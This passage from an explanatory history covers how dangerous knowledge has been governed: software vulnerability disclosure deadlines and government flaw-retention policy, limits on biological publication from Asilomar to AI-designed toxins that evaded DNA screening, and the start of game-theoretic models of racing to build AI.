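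Companies disliked maintaining separate domestic and export versions of a product, and some sold the weaker export version at home as well. Web servers kept supporting export-grade keys for compatibility after the government lifted the limits in 2000. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using these keys. The attacks, named FREAK and Logjam, worked against many of the world's most visited websites.

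## Coordinated disclosure of software flaws, 1988 to 2025

The researchers who found the FREAK and Logjam flaws warned browser makers before publishing, though no law required it. Security researchers had settled on this custom around 2000, after years of arguing with software companies, and enforced it mainly by threatening to publish.

### From the Morris worm to the 45-day deadline

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It spread partly through flaws in common Unix programs, and it made so many copies that machines slowed to a halt. It infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected, by a frequently quoted estimate. Administrators had no central source of warnings or repairs, so within weeks the Defense Department's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon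 University to set up the centre now called CERT/CC. It has coordinated reports of flaws ever since, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

At first the centre told the vendor about a flaw, waited for a fix and then published a short advisory. It set no deadline, and researchers complained that vendors left their reports unaddressed for months or years. In November 1993 the programmer Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted flaws in full, often with an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Supporters of this "full disclosure" thought that administrators needed the details to protect themselves and that vendors would act only when embarrassed. Opponents thought it gave working attacks to people who could never have written them. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called it "information anarchy" in 2001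 and blamed it for that year's worms.

Fixed deadlines were the compromise, giving vendors a period of secrecy and researchers a date on which it would end. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch (a repair that users can install). Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits.

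### One flaw from report to publication

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw to CERT/CC on 1 March. Staff check the report and may decline to help even if it is valid, for instance because the flaw is minor. If they accept it and try to contact the vendor that same day, the 45 days before publication end on 15 April. The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a patch and may warn other companies that build on its code. CERT/CC then publishes a note, and the flaw gets a standard number in a public catalogue. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw, and later publication if, for example, the repair means changing an established technical standard.

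Google's Project Zero, a team formed in 2014 to look for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the vendor releases a patch in that time, the team waits 30 days after the release so that users can install it. The table follows Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

| What happens after the report | When the details become public |
|---|---|
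| Vendor releases a patch on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Vendor releases a patch on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Vendor promises a patch within 14 days of the deadline and releases it on day 101 | Day 120 |
| Vendor has no patch by day 90 and promises none within 14 days | Day 90 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw; vendor releases a patch on day 5 | Day 35 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw; vendor has no patch by day 7 and gets no extension | Day 7 |

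The period shrinks to a week when attackers already know about the flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps victims uninformed. The 14-day extension came out of a dispute between competitors. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to patch it. Microsoft complained that Google was putting Microsoft's customers at risk to score a point, and Project Zero introduced the extension the next month.

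A patch often has to pass through several companies before it reaches anyone's device. A chip designer may patch its driver, the software that lets a device use the chip, months before a phone maker includes the patch in an update. Willis (2025) announced in July that Project Zero would try to shorten this delay. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, so that phone makers would know to ask for the patch.

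Willis denied that this would help attackers, since the notices contain no technical details. But a hint can be enough for others to find a flaw. In July 2008 Dan Kaminsky announced that he had found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and that vendors had just released patches for it. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he gave the details at a conference in August. Thomas Dullien, a German researcher, published a correct guess 13 days after the announcement. Kaminsky had named the exact function affected, whereas an entry reading "Apple, Image Codecs" gives a skilled attacker much less information.

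The trial was still running in November 2026. At that time *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public list, showed six unrepaired flaws past their deadline, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. For 46 of the 57 repaired flaws on the list, the team did not know when the repair had first reached a user's device.

### Why a deadline works without a law

Most software licences disclaim liability for damage, so a vendor bears only a small part of the losses a flaw causes its customers. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how this affects the timing of patches. In their model, a planner such as CERT/CC chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then chooses when to release a patch. Left alone, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society. The planner can speed it up by shortening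 the secret period, and in some cases the vendor then releases the patch on the day of disclosure.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A vendor can choose how many days to spend on a patch, which costs $3.24 million divided by that number, so a faster patch costs more. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know of it do $1,000 of damage a day. If it becomes public before the patch is released, the damage rises to $20,000 a day. The vendor bears a tenth of the damage, and all damage stops when it releases the patch.

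| Deadline | Day of patch | Cost of the work | Total damage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | $18,000 | $180,000 | $198,000 |
| 90 days | 90 | $36,000 | $90,000 | $126,000 |
| 57 days | 57 | $57,000 | $57,000 | $114,000 |
| 45 days | 45 | $72,000 | $45,000 | $117,000 |
| 30 days | 40 | $81,000 | $230,000 | $311,000 |

Without a deadline, the vendor bears only $100 of the damage each day, so it saves money by waiting until day 180. Once the flaw is public, each day costs the vendor $2,000, so it finishes exactly on time if the deadline is 90, 57 or 45 days. With a 30-day deadline, rushing to finish on time would cost the vendor more than finishing late. The flaw is then public and open to attack for ten days before it is fixed, which leaves everyone worse off than if there had been no deadline.

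The threat to publish works only if the vendor believes it. It is easy to believe because the finder loses almost nothing by publishing, and Project Zero has rarely made exceptions. Google Project Zero (2019), in an FAQ it has kept up to date, counts ten extensions of its deadlines in 2,103 cases.

Arora and Telang later tested the effect with other colleagues, and reported in 2010 that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Another 2010 study found that vendors repaired a flaw sooner when competitors' products had the same one. The first patch tends to reveal the flaw in the other products, so competition here pushes companies towards the safer course. In 1939 it pushed Joliot towards the riskier one, because scientists got credit for publishing first.

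For more than a decade before 2014, Google's researchers let vendors choose when flaws were published. Many repairs took more than six months, and some flaws were never repaired. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors repaired 1,629 of 1,927 flaws reported by Google's Project Zero team within the 90-day deadline and another 238 within a 14-day extension. The team published the other 60 unrepaired. By its own figures, the average repair time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because vendors were also moving to automatic updates and paying outsiders for reports. Vendors told Google that they sometimes prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

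A more basic objection is that finding and disclosing flaws may not make software safer. Eric Rescorla argued this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, first presented in 2004. Many users install patches late or never, so every disclosure exposes some of them to attackers who would not otherwise have known of the flaw. The benefit is that fewer flaws remain for criminals to find. Rescorla looked at several operating systems and found little evidence that the number of remaining flaws was falling. In 2006 Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter did find a decline in OpenBSD, whose programmers search for flaws unusually hard. If a very large number of flaws remain, repairing one protects people mainly when somebody else was about to find it.

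### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Two research groups published estimates in 2017 of how often separate groups find the same flaw, and the estimates seem to differ by a factor of about three. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart studied about 200 zero-days (flaws that the vendor does not yet know about) that a private group had found and written exploits for between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders had found and published less than 1 per cent of them within 90 days of the group's discovery, and about 5.7 per cent within a year. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

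Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked for flaws that two people had reported, using public records for software such as the Chrome browser and the Android phone system. Their first version, released in July, covered more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent were rediscovered within a year, according to Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos. In October they revised the estimate to 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. Many later discussions still quote the July figure.

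The samples explain much of the difference. RAND's flaws belonged to people who wanted them to stay secret and so had reason to prefer obscure ones. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to vendors, often for a reward, in products that many researchers were searching with similar tools. Both research teams also missed some rediscoveries. RAND counted an outsider's discovery only if it became public, so it would have missed a foreign intelligence service that found the same flaw and said nothing. The public records leave out anyone who found a flaw and kept or sold it.

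If others find flaws at a constant yearly rate *r*, the probability that a given flaw is still unknown to them after three years is (1 − *r*)³. At 5.7 per cent that is 0.943³, or 84 per cent. At 15 per cent it is 61 per cent, and at 20 per cent it is 51 per cent. A government holding 100 flaws would expect others to have found 16 of them after three years at the lowest rate and 49 at the highest.

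Neither data set fits a constant rate well. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. In RAND's figures for how long flaws lasted, which Durusau quotes, a quarter became public within 1.51 years and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. Interpolating between those two points leaves only about 60 per cent still secret after three years, well below the 84 per cent that the 5.7 per cent rate implies. The lifetimes probably include flaws that became public without an independent finder, but those also matter to anyone deciding whether to keep a flaw secret, so the lower figure is arguably the better guide.

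Discoveries can also cluster because researchers start asking the same question at the same time. Intel had been selling processors with the weakness behind Meltdown for about two decades when three separate teams reported it in 2017.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Governments also find flaws, and some would rather use them for spying than have them repaired. The United States decides case by case whether to disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests of the various agencies. Officials wrote the first version in 2010, but the public heard little about it until 2014. That year, the White House denied a news report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software, and explained in general terms how it made such decisions. It published the rules in November 2017.

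An agency that obtains a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which alerts the other agencies within one working day. They have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. Experts from the interested agencies then try to agree within another seven working days on whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. If they fail, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies, including Homeland Security, Commerce and the CIA, decides by majority vote. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. Board members weigh how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much harm it could do against the flaw's value for intelligence and police work. They are supposed to favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, and they review the flaws they keep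 secret each year.

Critics point out that the process rests on presidential policy, which a president can change without Congress, and that the agency with the most to gain from keeping flaws runs the secretariat. An agency that buys an exploit may also have signed an agreement not to disclose how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid outsiders to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery were as common as his group had found, the government should keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively. RAND's results suggest the opposite. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that those results would make the benefits of prompt disclosure fairly small, but cautions that the data set is small and may be unusual. Two former intelligence agency employees, Dave Aitel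 and Matt Tait, argued in 2016 that routine disclosure gives up intelligence for little gain in safety.

A withheld flaw can also be stolen, a risk that neither rediscovery study measured. According to former officials, the NSA had used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows, for about five years when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the group published the exploit in April. In May the WannaCry worm, which the American and British governments attributed to North Korea, used the exploit to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting British hospitals. Some victims had not installed the patch in the two months since its release.

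The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its review. Readers cannot tell from this figure how serious the other 9 per cent were, or how long the agency had used any of the flaws before disclosing them. A later official report said that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had withheld in earlier years.

In 2021 China began requiring vendors to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days of learning of them, usually long before a patch exists. That November an engineer at Alibaba, following the usual practice, reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, to its maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

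### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

In 2013 governments tried to control exports of tools that exploit software flaws. Companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. The 41 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, most of them Western, agreed on lists of arms and dual-use goods that each would control under its own law. In December they added an entry on "intrusion software". The term meant software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections to extract or alter data, or to make the computer run outside instructions.

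The drafters controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the "technology", or technical knowledge, for developing it. They left out the software itself because controlling it would have made every infected laptop an illegal export. But the entry described what the software did, and defenders and attackers do largely the same things. A researcher who explains to a vendor how an exploit defeats its protections passes on much the same knowledge as a spyware developer training a colleague.

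The European Union adopted the entry at the end of 2014. The Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015 and received more than 260 public comments, most of them hostile. Google said it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, to report flaws and discuss them with its own staff abroad. The American rules on deemed exports could require a licence even for a conversation with a foreign colleague in a California office. Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that autumn, citing the difficulty of complying with the rules.

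The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and in 2016 the United States reopened negotiations with the other members. Its delegation came to include working security researchers, among them Katie Moussouris, who had started Microsoft's rewards for reported flaws. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The first exemption in effect protects the researchers' existing custom of reporting a flaw to the people responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them. The United States issued its own rules in 2021, and they took effect in 2022.

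The control may not have restrained the spyware trade much. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, but members of the arrangement could still approve any sale. Neither China nor Israel was a member, though Israel, home of the spyware company NSO Group, follows the arrangement's lists voluntarily.

### Capabilities that nobody can patch

All of these arrangements, including the Wassenaar exemption, rest on the assumption that somebody can repair the flaw. That assumption was already weak for Spectre, a relative of Meltdown that exploits the way modern processors predict which instructions will come next. Project Zero gave the chip makers 216 days to address the two flaws. Software changes reduced the danger from Spectre and slowed some computers, but removing the flaw completely would have required redesigning the processors and replacing those already in use.

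A general AI capability differs even more from an ordinary software flaw. If a model can find flaws in other people's software, the maintainers can repair each one, and Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview in 2026 for that reason. But nobody can repair the ability to find flaws in the same way, because a developer that blocks it in one model leaves competitors' models and published weights unchanged. Other capabilities leave even less to repair, such as writing persuasive fraudulent messages, which exploits weaknesses in the people who read them.

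In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, warned AI researchers in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* against borrowing the case for openness from computer security. A software vendor can often write a patch quickly and send it to every user, but defences against the misuse of AI may require changes to institutions or people's habits, which take much longer and may never be complete. A 90-day disclosure deadline would put little pressure on anyone in such a case, because no single organisation could meet it.

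## Publication limits and conditional licences in biology, 1975 to 2025

Biologists have also had to handle dangerous knowledge that no vendor can fix with a patch. In 1974 they postponed certain experiments, so there were no results to withhold. Later disputes were over who should see results that already existed.

### The moratorium of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with DNA that could replicate in *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York phoned him to object that the work might spread cancer, and Berg postponed the riskiest part. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. Worried colleagues asked the National Academy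 of Sciences to study the hazards.

The Academy asked Berg to lead the work. In a July 1974 letter, he and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*), but did not ask anyone to withhold results. The first type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strains did not already have. The second would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange) or to the DNA of other viruses.

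About 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume the paused recombinant DNA experiments. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume them under safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including two signers of the 1974 letter. James Watson now wanted the moratorium lifted without such restrictions, and Cohen objected to endorsing a text he had not seen. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in 1976, which banned a few experiments and set the levels of laboratory containment and the weakened strains of bacteria required for the rest.

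Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that everyone observed the moratorium, but nobody inspected laboratories, so we can say only that nobody is known to have broken it. The moratorium still did much better than Szilard's appeal to physicists in 1939, a comparison Time's *Doomsday* drew soon after Asilomar. The people asking for restraint in 1974 included those best placed to do the experiments first, and they were giving up the same thing as everyone else. The pause covered a narrow range of work and ended with a meeting. NIH funded the great majority of the research and could withdraw its support, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out. A scientist who broke the moratorium to get ahead would have had to publish to get the credit, which would have revealed the violation.

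Private conditions on sharing materials worked less well. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to send out samples of some hybrid viruses unless recipients agreed to take precautions. Watson, who ran Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. NIH later made recipients sign an agreement, but according to Fredrickson a number of them broke it.

Competition also strained the later guidelines. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. By then companies were entering the field, and NIH's rules did not bind those without federal grants. In 1978 NIH partly remedied this by letting universities go on patenting recombinant DNA inventions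 made with its money, provided that companies licensing them followed the containment standards.

Berg doubted that the approach could be repeated, writing in 2004 that newer disputes involved economic self-interest and deep ethical disagreement. In a 2008 essay quoted by Portside, he urged publicly funded scientists to act early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". He may have understated the commercial interests of the 1970s. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a 2025 history, describes tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes even before the moratorium, and Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. However, no company yet had a product that a delay would have put at risk.

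### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his group had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo had obtained a similar result by a different method. Both said the work would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

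NIH had funded both projects. A 2004 report had listed kinds of experiment that should be reviewed for possible misuse, and this work fell under at least two of them. Yet a virologist on a panel that had looked at the research told *Scientific American* that the panel's members concentrated on laboratory safety and that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface" (*Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*). The government therefore took up the question of misuse only after the papers had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*.

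In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government on research that could be misused, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and NIH agreed. The board could not enforce its recommendation. Under the 1985 directive on fundamental research, the government was supposed to restrict such work by classifying it, which it had not done. The journals held the papers back anyway. *Science* made its cooperation conditional on a government plan for giving the full text to scientists who needed it.

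No plan emerged for limiting the papers to selected readers. Somebody would have had to hold the papers, decide which flu researchers and health officials could read them, and stop those readers from passing them on. American export rules made this harder because they exempt public information, and a paper sent only to selected foreigners might lose the exemption. The countries where H5N1 was circulating also had a strong claim to the details. Fouchier had started from a virus from Indonesia, which had stopped sharing samples in 2007 because it feared it would not get the resulting vaccines. A list of approved readers drawn up in Washington could have revived that dispute.

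A World Health Organization panel met in Geneva in February 2012 and preferred to publish the two H5N1 papers in full after a delay, judging that nobody could set up restricted access quickly enough. According to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*, Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had sponsored the research, then asked the NSABB to reconsider in light of new data presented at the Geneva meeting.

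The board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. In its statement on the decision, NIH cited the value of the findings for public health work already under way. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. The papers came out in May and June.

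The dispute delayed publication of the details by about half a year, but nobody used that time to build a defence that would have made publication safer. Redacting one paper would have achieved little, since two groups had reached similar results independently. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of research, which they extended to a year.

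### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had learned of Fouchier's project from the argument in America. It had no law on dangerous publications, and an export licence seemed to be "the only instrument available", according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations' disarmament office. On 7 March 2012 the health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export licence, as CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported. This requirement covered submitting a manuscript to *Science*, an American journal.

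European export rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier thought his work qualified. He initially said, "We will not apply for an export permit," in a statement reproduced in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April.

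Erasmus then challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court upheld the government's position, so Dutch groups would need a permit to publish similar studies. In the summer of 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling. The judges reasoned that the lower court had nothing to rule on, because Erasmus had applied for a licence and received it. The appeals court therefore left unsettled whether submitting such a paper is an export, as the *Progressive* case had left the born-secret doctrine.

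The Dutch licence requirement was legally binding, unlike the NSABB's advice, but it covered only one of the two groups. Kawaoka's group worked at an American university and did not need Dutch approval to publish.

### Control through research funding

American officials then concentrated on deciding which experiments to pay for. This happens earlier than publication, when nobody yet has a result to suppress.

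| Date | Measure | Research affected | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First federal policy on dual-use research of concern | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins | Funding agencies, and from 2015 universities too |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals | NIH could grant exceptions |
| December 2017 | Pause lifted; new review by the health department | Work expected to create or use enhanced pandemic pathogens | A department panel advises the funding agency |
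| May 2024 | Single policy to replace the earlier ones, effective a year later | A longer list of pathogens and experiments | Researchers and their institutions first; a federal department for the most dangerous category |
| May 2025 | Executive order | "Dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful | Agencies to suspend funding until a new policy is ready |

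The 2014 pause followed several accidents in government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had let ten of them resume before it ended. The review system that replaced the pause relied on funders to refer proposals, and they referred only a handful in its first years.

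President Trump signed the 2025 order on 5 May, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. He told officials to replace that policy within 120 days, but they missed the deadline. The order also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight.

Every measure in the table works through federal funding. A laboratory with other funding can carry on, and it may be unclear which source paid for what. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus without consulting NIH first. NIH said they should have, and the university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself. The 2025 order called for a plan to cover research without federal funding, including new legislation if necessary. The order could do little about foreign laboratories that do not want American grants.

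### Withholding part of a paper

In October 2013 two scientists at California's public health department, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, in a sick infant. Existing antitoxins did not appear to work against it. After consulting federal agencies, they published the discovery but withheld the gene sequence until someone developed an antitoxin. In coordinated disclosure, security researchers similarly withhold the details of a software flaw until a patch is available.

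Other botulism researchers complained that they could not check the claim without the sequence or the bacterium. Federal laboratories later studied the strain and found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The sequence became public, and concern subsided. The toxin was less dangerous than the researchers who withheld the sequence had feared, and their secrecy had probably delayed the discovery that hospitals already had a treatment.

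Companies that make DNA to order usually screen orders for sequences that resemble those of known toxins and pathogens. In 2023, while preparing for a workshop with the protein designer David Baker, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer. Nearly all the redesigned sequences got past the screening at four DNA companies, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A National Security Council official read the draft paper at the workshop and advised against distributing it.

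The researchers told the screening companies about the weakness before publishing and worked with them for months to repair the screening tools. The tests, all done on computers, covered more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern. After the repairs, the tools flagged on average about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. *Science* published the paper in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and software.

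The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the missing material and decides who has a legitimate need for it. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software that produces the redesigned sequences. Applicants give their identity, institution and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the system indefinitely. The terms allow material to be released if it is no longer dangerous, and custody to pass to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

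These rules supply most of what nobody could arrange for the H5N1 papers in early 2012, though here the researchers had two years to prepare and the screening companies were an obvious group to tell first. IBBIS is also not fully independent of the research, since its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the paper, according to an interview published by Microsoft. Nor can the arrangement stop a capable group from producing its own test set, because many protein-design tools are free to download. In that case, the repaired screening would protect the public only if the company filling the order screened at all, and American law did not require every company to do so.

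### Grading data by risk

The same concern has led to proposals for limiting the data used to train biological AI models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels of physical laboratories. Most biological data would stay at the open end of the scale. The controlled levels would hold data linking a pathogen's genes to properties such as how easily it spreads, an estimated 1 per cent of the total, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*. More than 100 researchers endorsed the idea, which Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares to the handling of health records. A companion proposal, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), would similarly check users of the riskier tools.

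There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of two families of biological models, Evo and ESM, left data such as the sequences of viruses that infect humans out of training. Their models did much worse on dangerous tasks but kept most of their useful abilities. However, a rival developer can put the data back if it is public, and much of it has been public for years. The proposal would therefore be most useful for data that nobody has yet collected.

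Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the proposed levels to the early weeks of 2020. Scientists posted the virus's genome openly on 10 January, and Moderna used it to design its vaccine within days. A review committee would have had to decide very quickly, or exempt such data in advance, to avoid delaying this work.

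### Patents that forbid uses

Some inventors have used patents to restrict how others use a technology. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, holds important patents on CRISPR, a method for cutting and changing DNA at a chosen place. It has granted more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014, according to its *Licensing gene editing systems*, and none allows human germline editing, which makes changes that children inherit.

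When the Broad licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it added three prohibitions, which Broad Institute's *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* sets out for farm licences generally. Licensees may not:

- make gene drives, which are genetic changes that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, so that they can spread through a wild population;
- create sterile seeds, which farmers would have to buy again every year;
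- develop tobacco for smoking (using tobacco plants for basic research or to make medicines is allowed).

In *The rise of the ethical license*, Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues see ethical restrictions in patent licences as a useful addition to government rules. A patent owner can write a restriction into a contract in weeks, while a legislature might take years. But the owner is not accountable to anyone for its choices, and the ban on using CRISPR on tobacco for smoking reflects a health institute's values more than any new danger from the technology.

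In 2014, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist now at MIT, and colleagues at Harvard described how CRISPR could build a gene drive, before anyone had made one that way. Harvard applied for a patent, and Esvelt planned to use it to allow gene-drive work only by scientists who published their plans before starting, so that other people could object before anyone made the organisms. He worried that scientists competing for credit would otherwise work in secret, and that a single escape could alter a wild species.

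Terms like these are easiest to enforce when one owner controls the technology, users have no good substitute, and the owner can identify them. A seed company is easy to identify because it sells its products openly and regulators examine many of them. It also has assets that a court could award to the patent holder. A small laboratory is harder to notice. The Broad does not require academic researchers to sign a licence, so its terms do not apply to many of the people who might build a gene drive first.

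Rival patents can let a user avoid one holder's conditions by getting a licence from another. The University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Vienna claim to have invented CRISPR editing before the Broad did, and in May 2025 an American appeals court told the Patent Office to reconsider the dispute. The Broad permanently lost one of its main European patents in 2020. Esvelt had a similar difficulty because the University of California, San Diego, sought its own patents on gene drives. Two of its researchers, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, had worked independently of him and published a gene drive in fruit flies in 2015.

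Rival patent owners can also agree on licence terms. In 2017 the Broad and DuPont Pioneer, a seed company that controlled other CRISPR patents for agriculture, began licensing their patents jointly and kept the Broad's prohibitions. A farm business that needed both sets of patents could no longer avoid these terms by licensing from DuPont Pioneer instead. Such an agreement lasts only while the owners benefit from it and covers only uses that need their patents.

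Patents also expire, and any patent from Harvard's gene-drive application would do so around 2035. After that, anyone could follow the published instructions without permission. The American government can use a patented invention at any time without the owner's consent and owes only compensation. Patents are also national, so the owner needs one in each country where it wants to enforce its terms, and a court there willing to enforce them.

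In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. The Broad's ban on germline editing had not stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

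## The first models of AI competition and the GPT-2 release, 2013 to 2022

A few researchers, most of them at Oxford, began studying how competition would affect dangerous AI several years before developers had much to withhold. They got a real case to study in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 and published only the smallest version.

### A race between two teams

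*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

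Each team values winning with a working AI at 1, and a disaster at 0 no matter who causes it. If a rival wins with a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 2 and *e* = 1, and neither knows even its own capability. Both then choose the same *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers *s* by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. An extra win is worth *s*, so the team gains *s*ε/2. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The loss is larger than the gain whenever *s* is below 1, so both teams take full precautions.

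If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the same kind of balance gives *s* = *c*/2. A weak team takes more risks than a strong one because it would rarely win otherwise.

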